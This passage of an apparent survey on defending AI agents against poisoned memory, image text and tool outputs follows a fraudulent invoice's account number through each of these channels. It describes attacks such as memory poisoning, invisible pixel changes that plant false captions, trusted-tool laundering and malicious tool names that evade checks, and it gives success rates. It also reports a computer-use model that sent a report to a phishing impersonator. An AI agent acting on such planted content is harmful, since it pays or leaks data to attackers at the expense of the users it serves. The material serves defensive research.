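| Note with 9028 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Invoice with 9028 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Register entry with 4471 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Note on Tuesday deliveries | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

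The default weights still put 9028 first. The higher trust weight puts the register entry first, but it also ranks a note about deliveries above an almost perfect match from outside. With that weight and a *k* of 2, the assistant could not have found the invoice if the employee had asked what account number it gave.

Karunanidhi's experiments show the same trade-off. With the higher trust weight, accuracy on the poisoned memories rose to 47.5%. In a second set, where nearly a fifth of the memories were harmless but untrusted, it rose further, from 31.67% to 70.00%. Part of this gain came from removing distractions, since none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer. In a third set, with no attack, the answers were in text from an untrusted channel. The higher weight removed that text for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 85.83% to 4.17%. In almost all of these cases, the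 model responded that it had no answer.

The third set is an extreme case, and Karunanidhi tested only one product. His attacker also didn't adapt to the defences, so a real attacker might do better. He suggests limiting how many places in the prompt untrusted text can take, but hasn't built this. In the example, the limit would put 4471 beside 9028. That might not be enough, because in the second set, without the defence, the retriever found the genuine evidence for 99.17% of questions and the model still got most of them wrong.

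### Filtering by use before ranking

Both weight settings give a memory one trust value for every request. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, make the decision depend on what the request needs. Their system sorts claims into five kinds, ordered by how much they bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description reports a source's content, such as "the invoice lists account 9028". An attribute states a fact that the agent's answers should agree with, such as "the supplier's account is 9028". A preference guides choices made for someone, a rule applies whenever its condition holds, and a permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may believe.

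Each claim *x* has a kind κ(*x*) and an authority α(*x*), the highest kind that its source may establish. The user's own words can establish any kind. Web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs can establish only descriptions. The claim's effective level is the lower of the two:

λ(*x*) = min(κ(*x*), α(*x*))

Before any search, a language model reads the request *q* and decides what kind of claim it needs, *u*(*q*), and which party it concerns, *t*(*q*). Every claim also has a scope *s*(*x*), the parties over whom its source has authority. The system admits the claim if

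λ(*x*) ≥ *u*(*q*), and either *u*(*q*) = description or *t*(*q*) is in *s*(*x*).

It ranks the admitted claims by similarity only after that step, then takes the top *k*. In the accounts example, we can treat the company as one party and suppose that finance has directly told the assistant to remember account 4471.

| Claim | Kind | Authority | Level λ | "What account does the invoice give?" (needs a description) | "Pay the supplier" (needs an attribute) |
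|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 9028, from the invoice | Attribute | Description | Description | Admitted | Withheld |
| Account 4471, from finance | Attribute | Permission | Attribute | Admitted | Admitted |

For the question about the invoice, 9028 is the right answer and the assistant can find it. For the payment, the system removes 9028 before ranking, so its similarity of 0.94 no longer matters. However, the system would also withhold 4471 if the assistant had read it from the register through a tool, because SAFE-Mem, like AuthMem-Bench, assigns its lowest level to all tool outputs.

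Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark by Dash and colleagues, but counted an attack as successful only if a later answer endorsed the planted claim or acted on it. The table gives results without a defence and with SAFE-Mem. The last column comes from LoCoMo, which tests recall over long conversations and involves no attacker.

| Model | Successful attacks | Requests to remember fulfilled | Correct answers on LoCoMo |
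|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% → 2.6% | 75.9% → 86.3% | 50.2% → 61.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% → 6.2% | 79.5% → 85.9% | 39.5% → 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% → 1.5% | 71.5% → 84.3% | 50.4% → 53.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% → 1.9% | 78.3% → 83.1% | 44.2% → 47.0% |

A strict form of Louck's design that withholds everything derived from outside text kept attack success at 2.7% or less but fulfilled fewer than 10% of requests to remember something. SAFE-Mem is much more useful because it evaluates the user's sentences separately from the document that came with them.

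SAFE-Mem's better LoCoMo scores are not due to the filter, which lowered the score by nearly four points with each model. SAFE-Mem also stores passages in the speakers' original words, and with the filter off, the same memory scored 64.9% with GPT-5.6-terra and 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini. On LongMemEval, overall accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.2% to 58.2%, but accuracy on the 30 questions about the user's preferences halved, from 33.3% to 16.7%.

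Withholding a claim that failed the test worked better than showing it with a warning. Attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini when the prompt included these claims marked as descriptions. SAFE-Mem does not try to detect false facts. If a web page gives the wrong height for a mountain and someone asks how high it is, the request may need only a description, in which case the wrong figure passes.

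### The model that classifies the request

The filter is exact once it has *u*(*q*), but a language model chooses that value. The model reads only the request, so text planted in memory can't influence its choice. On 150 requests that Li and colleagues labelled themselves, GPT-5.6-terra's choice matched their label 84.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's matched 68.7% of the time.

Many of these errors do not affect security. Outside text never ranks higher than a description, so confusing a preference with a rule does not let it into the prompt. Mistaking a description for a higher kind can let it in, while the reverse error withholds text that the user wanted. The two models agreed with the researchers on whether a text was a description or a higher kind in 94.0% and 85.3% of cases.

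The weaker model's errors were also concentrated among requests where mistakes are dangerous. Of the requests that attackers had targeted to obtain passwords and similar secrets, GPT-4o-mini classified 44.1% as needing only a description, while GPT-5.6-terra classified none that way. Even so, no type of attack succeeded more than 11.3% of the time with SAFE-Mem, so a wrong classification did not usually lead to a successful attack.

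"Which account does the supplier use?" is hard to classify because an account number fits the classifier's definitions of both a description (what is true of the world) and an attribute (a lasting property of someone or something). If the model chooses "description", both texts containing 9028 return to the top of the ranking.

SAFE-Mem has a second check for tool calls that does not depend entirely on the classifier. It blocks a call if an identifier, such as an account number, is missing from the user's request and appears in the prompt only in memories below the required level. That level is at least "attribute", and higher if the request needs it. A payment to 9028 based on the stored note would fail this check even if the classifier had wrongly chosen "description". But the check covers only identifiers that came from memory. If the filter withheld the note and the assistant reopened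 the thief's email to find the number, the check would allow the payment.

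## OCR and screen reading: text taken from images

The invoice attached to the thief's email was a scanned image, so it contained no text that a retriever could search. OCR converted it to ordinary text before the assistant's retriever ranked it against the employee's request. Whether the assistant can tell where the number 9028 came from depends on what the host recorded during the conversion.

### From pixels to a stored note

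Agents get text from images mainly in two ways. OCR transcribes the characters on the page. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also write a caption, such as "a scanned invoice from an office supplier". *M3Exam* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that combines these methods. The system captions each photo, transcribes the numbers as well if the picture is a chart or table, and stores each document page as its text plus a one-sentence summary. It attaches this text to the conversation turn in which the file arrived, so an ordinary text retriever can find it.

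The system first tries to answer a question from the stored text. It opens the original picture only if that answer seems unreliable or the question appears to need the picture. This saves a lot of processing, but an agent can rely on a caption for months without anything checking it against the picture.

The system also marks whether an entry came from an image, a document page or a chart. This mark helps with ranking but is not an origin label, because an invoice from a thief and one that finance scanned itself would both count as document pages. The accounts assistant's invoice loses more at each step:

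| Stage | What the assistant has | What it no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Email with attachment | The sender's address, the time and the file | Nothing is missing yet |
| Scanned page | The picture, with its layout and letterhead | The sender, unless the host records it with the file |
| OCR text | The characters "account 9028" | The layout, and how certain the software was of each digit |
| Stored note | "The supplier's account ends in 9028" | Any sign that the number came from an invoice |

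The host can avoid this loss just by copying the email's label at each step, as the lowest-level rule requires. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, argues that developers commonly skip this because they assume OCR output is neutral and can be treated much like the user's own prompt. Words in a picture can then act as instructions. Schwarz draws this point from earlier research, and his own experiments used only text.

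### Misread, hostile and hidden content

OCR can misread a character even when nobody is attacking the system. If it reads 4471 as 4477 on a genuine invoice, the assistant stores a false number. Sharper scans and better software reduce such errors. A model that transcribes a passage from an image can also replace unclear words with plausible ones.

*OCR-Memory* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this second kind of error in an agent's memory of its own past work. It stores that history as page images, which take about a tenth as many tokens as the same pages in text. Each passage in an image has a numbered box. A vision model outputs only the numbers of the passages that seem relevant, and ordinary code fetches the original wording from a text log. The recovered text matched the log every time, compared with 84.3% when the model wrote out the passages itself.

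This protects the wording between storage and retrieval. At this step the model cannot invent a passage or drop the source of a claim, both of which can happen during consolidation. Code could also return the passage's origin label, although OCR-Memory's records list only details such as the time and the task. The model can still pick the wrong passage, and its top choice was the relevant one in 78.6% of cases. If the log contains a thief's account number or an old OCR error, the system will return it exactly. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test any attacks.

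Hostile text can also mislead an agent that reads it correctly, as the thief's invoice did. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports a similar failure in Anthropic's commercial computer use service, in which a Claude model operates a computer from screenshots. With the default settings and safety classifiers in place, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on a phishing email in two of ten tasks, sending a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled a colleague's. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all the user's tasks.

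This laboratory test with made-up data shows that the product's default safeguards can miss a fraud that is fully visible on the screen. The researchers chose the ten tasks because they seemed hard, so the result does not show how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

Software can read content that a person looking at the same screen can't see. A page can contain tiny or nearly transparent text, hidden elements, or labels meant only for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can also alter how a vision model describes an image. An employee asked by the company to check each image before the assistant stored it would find nothing wrong.

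### False memories from altered images

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts an agent's memory using only invisible changes to an image's pixels. The attacker can alter a picture on its way to the agent, for example through a compromised image host, but cannot write any text or access the agent's model or memory. The captioning model then misdescribes the picture, and the memory system stores the false caption. An agent could remember a healthy meal as a high-calorie one and base later diet advice on that error.

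The researchers tested five memory systems, including Mem0, with GPT-4o. When they invisibly altered pictures that the user had also described in words, an average of 61.6% of later answers resembled the attacker's chosen picture. Openly substituting the attacker's picture raised this only slightly, to 67.9%. When they invisibly altered pictures on a new topic, with nothing else in memory to contradict them, 58.4% of answers contained the false claim.

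The 61.6% overstates the damage, because the share of correct answers fell by only about 17%. Many answers were available from the conversation's text. The rates also varied between systems. Mem0 had 61.8% for described pictures and 37.5% for new topics, while NGMemory, which links memories in a graph, had 37.2% and 81.3%. Each system's new-topic rate is a multiple of one sixteenth, so it probably comes from about 16 questions.

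With GPT-4o-mini and four of the memory systems, the attack's average success rate on new topics was 35.9%. Having a language model judge each caption before storage did not lower this rate, because the false captions were fluent and plausible and the judge had no reliable picture to compare them with. Blurring each picture before captioning lowered the rate to 15.6%, and compressing it lowered it to 18.8%. Bouzidi and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may survive both. Blurring might also make the small print on an invoice unreadable.

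*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use websites and consult a memory of text and images. The attacker can add a few entries to that memory but cannot change the model or the retriever. One part of the planted material makes the agent likely to retrieve the entries when a particular visual mark appears on a page. Another part uses faint text and small pixel changes to make the model put the memory ahead of the user's request. A third part states what the attacker wants, such as an unauthorized payment, and the attacker can replace it without redoing the other two.

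Like the planted texts in PoisonedRAG, this material works only if the agent retrieves it and then follows it. The researchers tested 48 combinations of three web agents, four models and four kinds of malicious goal. The agents retrieved the planted material at least 90% of the time in 47 of them, but overall success ranged from 22.5% to 99.15%. Both extremes came from GPT-5.4 in the same agent, where the attack worked most often when the goal was to send the agent to a phishing site and least often when the goal was to leak private data.

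The planted text accounted for most of the success. In one combination, planted text alone, as in other text-based memory poisoning, succeeded in 73.6% of cases. Faint text in an image raised this to 84.9%, and pixel changes raised it to 94.0%. Fixed safety rules then reduced it to 77.7%, and a safety classifier reduced it to 75.9%.

These rates assume that the malicious entries are already in memory, but many of the attacks that Dash and colleagues tested failed to get entries into memory. The claim that MemVenom leaves ordinary work unaffected also has little support. One of the three agents completed less than a fifth of its ordinary tasks before the attack, so its performance had little room to fall.

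### Comparing three views of a page

Besides a screenshot, a browser can give an agent the page structure (a tree of elements built from the page's code) and the accessibility tree, which lists elements by name and role for screen readers. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) use all of these to check an agent's claims before it acts, a design they call evidence-carrying agents.

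The model proposes an action, and the system looks up the conditions for that type of action. A click, for example, requires that an element with the right label is at that position, fits the task and comes from a safe source. Separate programs then examine the page structure, the OCR text and the accessibility tree, and issue certificates for what they find. A gate written in ordinary code checks the conditions using these certificates, never the model's own statements about the page, and then allows the action, asks the user or blocks it.

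Each certificate records a value and its position, source, time, confidence and trust label, along with the program that issued it. In one example, OCR finds the words "Pay Vendor A" with a confidence of 0.93 and labels them as untrusted visual text. The label depends on where the text came from, not on how confident OCR is in the characters, so the number 9028 read from an invoice with 99% confidence would still be untrusted. When a condition depends on a value's source, the gate requires at least one program to report a trusted source and none to report an untrusted one.

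The researchers tested this on 200 tasks they had generated. In 70, the page contained a malicious instruction. In another 70, the page led the agent to believe something false but contained no instruction that a filter could detect. The gate blocked all 140 unsafe actions, and the agent completed all 60 harmless tasks. The true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 2.7%. When the gate consulted only one channel, 40% of the false-belief attacks passed. This 40% figure is less well supported than the result of zero failures, because the appendix cited for it describes a different experiment.

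A separate test is a better basis for comparing channels. Four kinds of attack on the accessibility tree fooled the program that read it in all 400 attempts, even after the researchers had strengthened the system. The complete gate blocked every attempt. In a live browser, the system blocked all 85 unsafe actions, allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones, and referred the other five to the user.

### When one author controls every channel

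Zhang, Zheng and Yang estimate the benefit of several channels with a formula. Let ε₁ to εₙ be the probabilities that each channel wrongly certifies a claim. If their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is at most

ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

If two channels each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. Without independence, they could fail together up to 10% of the time, because the only general limit on the probability of joint failure is the smallest of the individual probabilities.

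On a web page, the independence of these channels is doubtful because the browser produces the page structure, the visible page and the accessibility tree from code supplied by the page's author. Comparing them can expose an author who hides text from human readers or gives a button a false label. But if a fake supplier website openly displays 9028, all three will correctly show 9028, and their agreement will not establish that the account belongs to the supplier.

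The researchers also attacked two channels at once. All 100 attacks passed with some of the protections removed, and none of 300 passed with the protections in place. They note that both results match the formula, but each channel in these tests failed either always or never. Since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0 whether or not the channels are independent, the tests do not show what happens when errors are partly related. The researchers acknowledge that the formula no longer applies if an attacker controls all the channels and the record of where the page came from. They conclude that each channel needs its own protection.

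The system therefore defends against a fake website by using information from outside the page, such as the user's instruction, the browser's record of the site's address and a list of approved sites. Attackers can then target the record of origin too. In a test where the attacker could remove or rename the fields that the checking software relied on, 428 of 600 attacks passed the check.

A scanned invoice is harder to check than a web page because it has no page structure or accessibility tree to compare with the OCR text. The gate can still refuse the payment since the invoice came from an outside email, but only someone other than the sender can confirm the number.

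### Hiding what outsiders can write

Seip and colleagues sort the screen by who can influence each part. They call a region user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can cause it to show something different, regardless of who typed the words. Their system, SA-CUA, uses two models, and the one that plans and acts never receives the full screen. It follows these rules:

- Page content is hidden from the planning model by default. Browser controls and application menus stay visible.
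- The system uncovers a region if a stored rule for that type of page marks it as trusted. A language model drafts the rules from an accessibility tree that shows only the length of each text, so a malicious post cannot influence the draft. Ordinary code applies the finished rules.
- The planning model may click or type only in trusted regions.
- A second model receives the whole screen but has no tools. It can return only specific types of value, such as a date or an email address, and the planning model cannot read the value until the system has checked it against a trusted source.

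A page's code can make its accessibility tree misleading. One setting removes an element from the tree, and another moves an element to a different part of it, where a rule might treat it as trusted. Hiding content by default handles removed elements, because anything without an entry in the tree stays covered. For moved elements, the design relies largely on assuming that the operators of approved sites are honest and that attackers can write only content such as posts, reviews and emails. The design would not protect a user who had approved a fraudulent site.

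The table compares SA-CUA with an unprotected agent. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3.8-27B and the second for GPT-5.6-Luna. An attack on Qwen counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6-Luna had one run.

| Measure | Unprotected | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by adding an instruction | 46.2% / 38.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded by replacing a value | 43.6% / 38.5% | 0% / 0% |
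| User tasks completed during the instruction attacks | 95.4% / 98.5% | 86.2% / 81.5% |
| Ordinary computer tasks completed | 58.3% / 58.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 90.9% / 91.9% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

SA-CUA stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer ordinary tasks, often because a task required acting on outside information it could not verify. In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, it also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when repeated prompt text was cached.

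The system hides much of the screen unnecessarily. Seip and colleagues labelled 20,744 screen elements by hand and compared their labels with the system's rules. The rules exposed no untrusted free text, but those drafted by GPT-5.6-Luna hid 61.8% of the trusted elements and those drafted by Qwen hid 76.8%. A competing method shows everything except what a model marks as untrusted. On web pages, it hid about 5% of the trusted elements but exposed 36.7% to 44.1% of the untrusted free text.

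One shortcut in SA-CUA uncovers short texts that match a fixed pattern, such as a price, a date or a reference number, on the grounds that they are too short to contain an instruction. With the shortcut on, about 60% of the untrusted elements of this kind became visible. But a false account number could match such a pattern.

If 9028 stays covered, the planning model can use it only after a check. The component that works out the expected value never receives the invoice. It could look up the account number in finance's register, find 4471 and reject 9028. Some requests have no separate source to check against. If a user asks an agent to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only place that mentions that condition. The agent then has to ask the user or give up the task.

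## Tool outputs: known sender, uncertain content

The assistant could have found 4471 by looking up the supplier in finance's register. That look-up and the fetching of the thief's email are both tool calls. The host knows which tool sent each reply, but only the register is a good source for an account number. Microsoft's rule that all tool messages are untrusted is a safe default, but an agent that applied it strictly could not rely on its own company's register.

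### What a tool supplies

A tool gives the agent several kinds of text. Before any call, the model reads a description of the tool, with its name and the arguments it takes. A call then returns data or, if it fails, an error message. The text can also include claims about what the tool does or has done, such as "read-only" before a call or "payment sent" after one.

A tool's description can steer the model before the model calls any tool. Research on poisoned tools had concentrated on the description field, but *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a report from the security company CyberArk, found that attackers can use the entire schema, the structured definition of the tool. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) ranks descriptions lowest of five levels of trust, below even untrusted results, because a hostile server can rewrite them. Its Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) stores a hash of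 each tool's input schema at the first call and blocks later calls if the schema has changed. ARM's schema check does not detect a tool whose behavior changes while its schema stays the same.

Error messages reach the model in much the same way as data. In the 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a reply is one object with some text and a flag that shows whether it is an error. The security vendor Descope warns that the text of an error could contain hidden instructions.

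A tool's refusal can leak information even when it is accurate. In Chinaei's example, planted text makes an agent request a protected password file. The host refuses, but its reply of "permission denied" instead of "file not found" reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker. ARM blocks the next tool call after a refusal because the refusal may have influenced that call. This stopped the attack in the one scenario Chinaei built for it, but the rule can also block a harmless call that follows a refusal.

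*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) describes how servers can label their own tools as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol blog suggests that a host might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask the user before running a destructive one. A hostile server could avoid that question by labelling its tool as read-only. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) therefore requires hosts to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

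A tool's report of failure can also be wrong. If the payment tool reports an error after the money has left, a second attempt pays the supplier twice. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, deals with this by using up a one-time permission before the tool runs and not restoring it if the tool reports a failure. A payment that really did fail then needs a new permission.

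### What a signed reply establishes

Authentication verifies who is communicating, and integrity checks ensure that nobody has altered a message in transit, according to RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*. Louck suggests authenticating a tool through a connection on which both ends prove their identity, access tokens that work for only one service, or signed replies. With these measures in place, the host can be confident that a reply came from the company's mail server and that nobody changed it on the way.

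A tool can attest a fact, rather than just sign its output, if it can verify that fact and the company relies on it for that fact. An honest mail server can validly sign a reply that contains the thief's email. The server can verify that the message arrived and what it said, but not whose account 9028 is. A search tool has the same limitation, because strangers wrote the pages it returns.

| Tool | What it can attest | What it cannot attest |
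|---|---|---|
| Finance's register of suppliers | The account that finance has on record | That the supplier still uses the account |
| Bank's registry of accounts | The account on record for a customer | That the company owes that customer money |
| Mail tool | That a message with this text arrived | That the text is true |
| Web search | That a page contained this text when the service read it | That the page is right |
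| Payment tool | That the bank accepted the order | That the company should have placed the order |

Someone who knows the business has to draw up this list, because a tool's technical definition does not show what it is an authority on. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system that gives the lowest trust level to anything a tool reads from web pages, files, messages or outside services, unless a trusted attestation for that particular tool justifies a higher one.

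### Trust in a field, for a use

A single tool reply can mix facts for which the tool is a reliable source with text it only passes on. Chinaei gives the example of a contact record in which the name is trustworthy but an outsider supplied the email address. ARM can give the two fields different trust levels, and it blocked an email to that address. A simpler check, which only tested whether the address had appeared in an earlier tool result, let the email through. *PACE* (2026) describes a similar design that records a separate origin for each argument and each field of a tool's output.

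The same field can also be fine for one purpose and dangerous for another. Fan and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to summarize a website and email the summary to the boss. The website has to influence the body of the email, since that is the task, but it must not influence the recipient. A rule that looks only at the whole call must either block the summary or let the website redirect it. PACT instead sets a minimum trust level for each argument and allows the call only if

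level(value) ≥ required level(argument), for every argument.

The recipient needs a high trust level, but the body does not. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, no attack succeeded against PACT with the three strongest of five models. The agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of the users' tasks, though this was 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier design that separates planning from the processing of tool outputs. Much of the remaining difficulty is in labelling. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labelling correctly identified what an argument does 87.1% of the time and where a value came from 77.4% of the time.

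A value can come from an authoritative field and still be the wrong one to use. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a report to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address is genuine, but the user did not ask for it. In 50 such tests, a check on origin alone let through every wrong call. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the user asked for. It stopped all 50 wrong calls and completed all 50 matching harmless tasks.

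A stricter check, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50 wrong calls. But it refused 16 of the 50 harmless tasks because the user had referred to a person (3 tasks) or an online service (13 tasks) by a familiar name instead of the exact address. IntentFlow avoids this with hand-made lists of such names. The researchers also gave it a correct statement of what each user wanted, so the tests do not measure how well an agent would work that out itself.

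In Agenra, before the task begins, the application names one look-up tool, the exact arguments for the call and the one field of the reply that may supply the address. For the accounts assistant, this could be the account field in the register's reply about this supplier. No other tool can supply the account by claiming to be the register. If a second look-up returns a different account, the system accepts neither for the rest of the task. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory could still return a wrong address, and their system would use it.

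### When a trusted tool repeats what it was given

Suppose the assistant passes the thief's email to a formatting tool that the company runs. The tool returns the line "Supplier account: 9028". If the host labels text only by the channel it arrived on, it will label this line as trusted because a company tool returned it. Louck calls this a trusted-tool echo. It is a form of laundering that can happen even when the tool and its connection work correctly.

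Chinaei tested a similar case, in which an email asked for a $50,000 transfer and a formatting tool rewrote the request. A check that looked only at the text's immediate source accepted the rewritten request. ARM traced the text back through the tool to the email and blocked the next step.

A record of sources does not help if it traces content only as far as the tool. Louck tested, on three models, a defence that uses such records to decide what to allow. When the defence allowed cases with unclear sources, attacks that used the agent's own summaries succeeded 78% of the time and echo attacks 74%. When it refused those cases, the summary attacks stopped working, but the echo attacks still succeeded 74% of the time. The record traced them to a trusted tool, so their source did not count as unclear.

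The host usually can't see how a tool produces its output, but it does know what it passed to the tool. Louck therefore applies the lowest-level rule at the boundary of the call:

level(output) = min(level(tool), level(argument 1), …, level(argument *n*))

Here level(tool) is the trust level of the material the tool itself adds. The formula includes it because a web search for the supplier's account can have a trustworthy argument and still return a stranger's text. In Louck's version, the arguments also include any memories the host passes into the call. With his complete design, none of 192 echo attacks on eight models succeeded, although the test assumed the original labels were correct.

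Now suppose the assistant asks the register whether 9028 is the right account. The call has two arguments. The supplier's name appears in the employee's request, so it is trusted. The number 9028 comes from the email, so it is untrusted. The reply has four fields:

| Field in the reply | Value | Where the value comes from | Level under the plain rule | Level if the register's own fields keep theirs |
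|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The supplier's name | Register | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Account checked | 9028 | The argument | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Account on record | 4471 | Register | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Match | No | A comparison of the two accounts | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The plain rule correctly keeps 9028 untrusted when the register repeats it, but it also lowers the trust level of 4471, which finance entered and the thief never touched. The last column adds an exception for a value that an authoritative source supplies from its own records to replace the one it received. The assistant sent 9028 and the register returned 4471, so 4471 keeps the register's trust level.

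This exception is safe only if the argument that selects the record is trusted. If the look-up had taken the supplier's name from the thief's email, the thief could have named a different supplier, and the register would have returned that supplier's genuine account number. The company would then have paid the wrong party. Agenra prevents this by fixing the exact arguments of the look-up in advance. Louck's rule has no exception for single fields. It treats a reply as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative tools and all the inputs are trusted.

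### Where the rule marks too much, or too little

Employees often give instructions that depend on details in an email. If an employee asks the assistant to "pay the invoice that came this morning", the assistant has to take the invoice number from the message and use it to find the company's own purchase order. Because the assistant selected the order using an untrusted number, the entire order becomes untrusted, even though the company's staff wrote it. Someone then has to confirm a payment that may be ordinary.

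The "no match" result in the table is also untrusted, although it is the warning the company needs. The host can still show it to the employee, since showing a warning requires much less authority than sending money. A currency converter has a similar problem. If the amount comes from an outside invoice, the converted amount is untrusted, and so is the exchange rate in the reply unless the host treats the rate as a separate authoritative field.

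*ChainCaps* (2026) applies the same caution to sets of permitted destinations instead of a single scale. If a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, then

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where *B* is the set of destinations a value may reach and Pass(*t*) is the set that the tool allows. The output may go only where the tool and all the inputs allow. The system also keeps such a set for the model's whole prompt, because nobody can tell which words in the prompt caused the next tool call. One restricted document can therefore limit many later calls that have nothing to do with it.

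The rule can also miss untrusted text, because it covers only the inputs the host knows about. Suppose the assistant saves 9028 in a contacts tool on Monday. On Friday it looks up the supplier there, using the name from the employee's request. All of Friday's arguments are trusted, and if the company has listed the contacts tool as authoritative, 9028 comes back as trusted. To avoid this, the contacts tool would have to keep the label from Monday. Agenra requires tools to declare everything they read, but it depends on those declarations being complete, as the HCP runtime does with its adapters.

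### A hostile tool with a valid credential

These rules assume that the host can tell one tool's supplier from another's, which may not be possible on a web page. WebMCP, a standard being drafted at the web standards body W3C, lets pages offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A page often runs scripts from several companies, such as a shop and an advertiser. The browser treats all these scripts as having the same origin, and the draft defines no boundary between their tools.

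Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, built a defence against hostile scripts of this kind. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives it a credential that other scripts cannot forge. A script must present that credential to replace or remove the tool later. In their tests without the credentials, all 20 attempts to tamper with other scripts' tools succeeded. With the credentials, none did.

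A hostile script can also register its own tool and receive a valid credential, just as the shop does. The credential shows that the same holder has controlled the tool since registration, but not who that holder is or whether the shop trusts it. Fixing this would require the browser to record which script registered each tool and the shop to declare which scripts it trusts. Lee and colleagues recommend both changes to the standard but did not test them.

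They tested how much the browser's labels help when a tool with a valid credential contains malicious text. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received data.

| Defence | Attacks through tool descriptions | Attacks through returned data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Browser's trust labels | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, with fixed rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
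| Labels, with a second model that reads the text first | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels alone made almost no difference. The browser assigns them when a tool is registered, before the tool has returned anything, and it had labelled the malicious tools as trusted. The second model, which has no tools of its own, did much better because it judged the returned text instead of the label.

Even with descriptions stripped out, a tool's name can be enough to make an agent call it. With this defence, no attacks succeeded when the name was irrelevant to the task, but 70% succeeded when it sounded like an essential step. The second model stopped all of these, but an attacker who knew its instructions and could revise each attempt got 15 of 16 attacks past it by moving the misleading content from the description into the name. Lee and colleagues suggest delaying every call until the system has checked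 all the text about a tool, including its name.

Data returned by a tool can also affect an agent after the tool is removed. In one scenario, a tool on one page returned text containing an instruction to make a bank transfer. Removing the tool when the agent moved to another page only lowered the attack success rate from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. The attacks stopped when the system also withdrew trust from everything the tool had returned.

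WebMCP-Phalanx also monitors what tools do. If a supposedly read-only tool sends data over the network, the system lowers the tool's trust label. This happens only after the tool has run, so it cannot prevent the first leak. The tests ran in a real browser, but code in the page imitated the browser's part of the defence. A version built into the browser should be harder to attack.

### Hostile tools and poisoned look-ups

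Attackers already publish malicious tools for agents that people use. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed hundreds of malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for the agent program OpenClaw. The add-ons were disguised as tools for trading, managing cryptocurrency wallets and office work, but once installed or run, they could steal passwords, browser data and documents. Users install these add-ons themselves, often without central review. Even a valid signature from the publisher would not have shown that an add-on's behavior matched its description.

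ClawHavoc's add-ons did their damage by running code, so the campaign doesn't show how often false data from a tool leads a model to act. Louck measured this with eight commercial and open models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each agent could search the web or a set of notes, consult a trusted internal registry, and make a payment or send data. Without a defence, the agents fetched a poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 trials. When the host tracked the origin of each value from one call to the next, none of the attacks succeeded.

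Louck ran these trials on a small set of scenarios in a test program, not in a product with real customers. The agents could use a trusted registry throughout, but in most trials they acted on the number from the untrusted look-up.

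## Keeping origin labels through summaries and copies

The contacts tool returned 9028 as a trusted number because nobody kept Monday's label until Friday. An agent's memory can lose a label the same way, usually when the agent writes a summary. The host saved the accounts assistant's note about 9028 under the assistant's own name. When an employee asks for a payment weeks later, the retriever returns the note without the thief's email.

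Ouyang and Hou treat this as the hardest case for a memory defence, because the agent writes the harmful note itself. It may also summarize its own summary several times before anyone asks for something sensitive.

### What the signature on a summary proves

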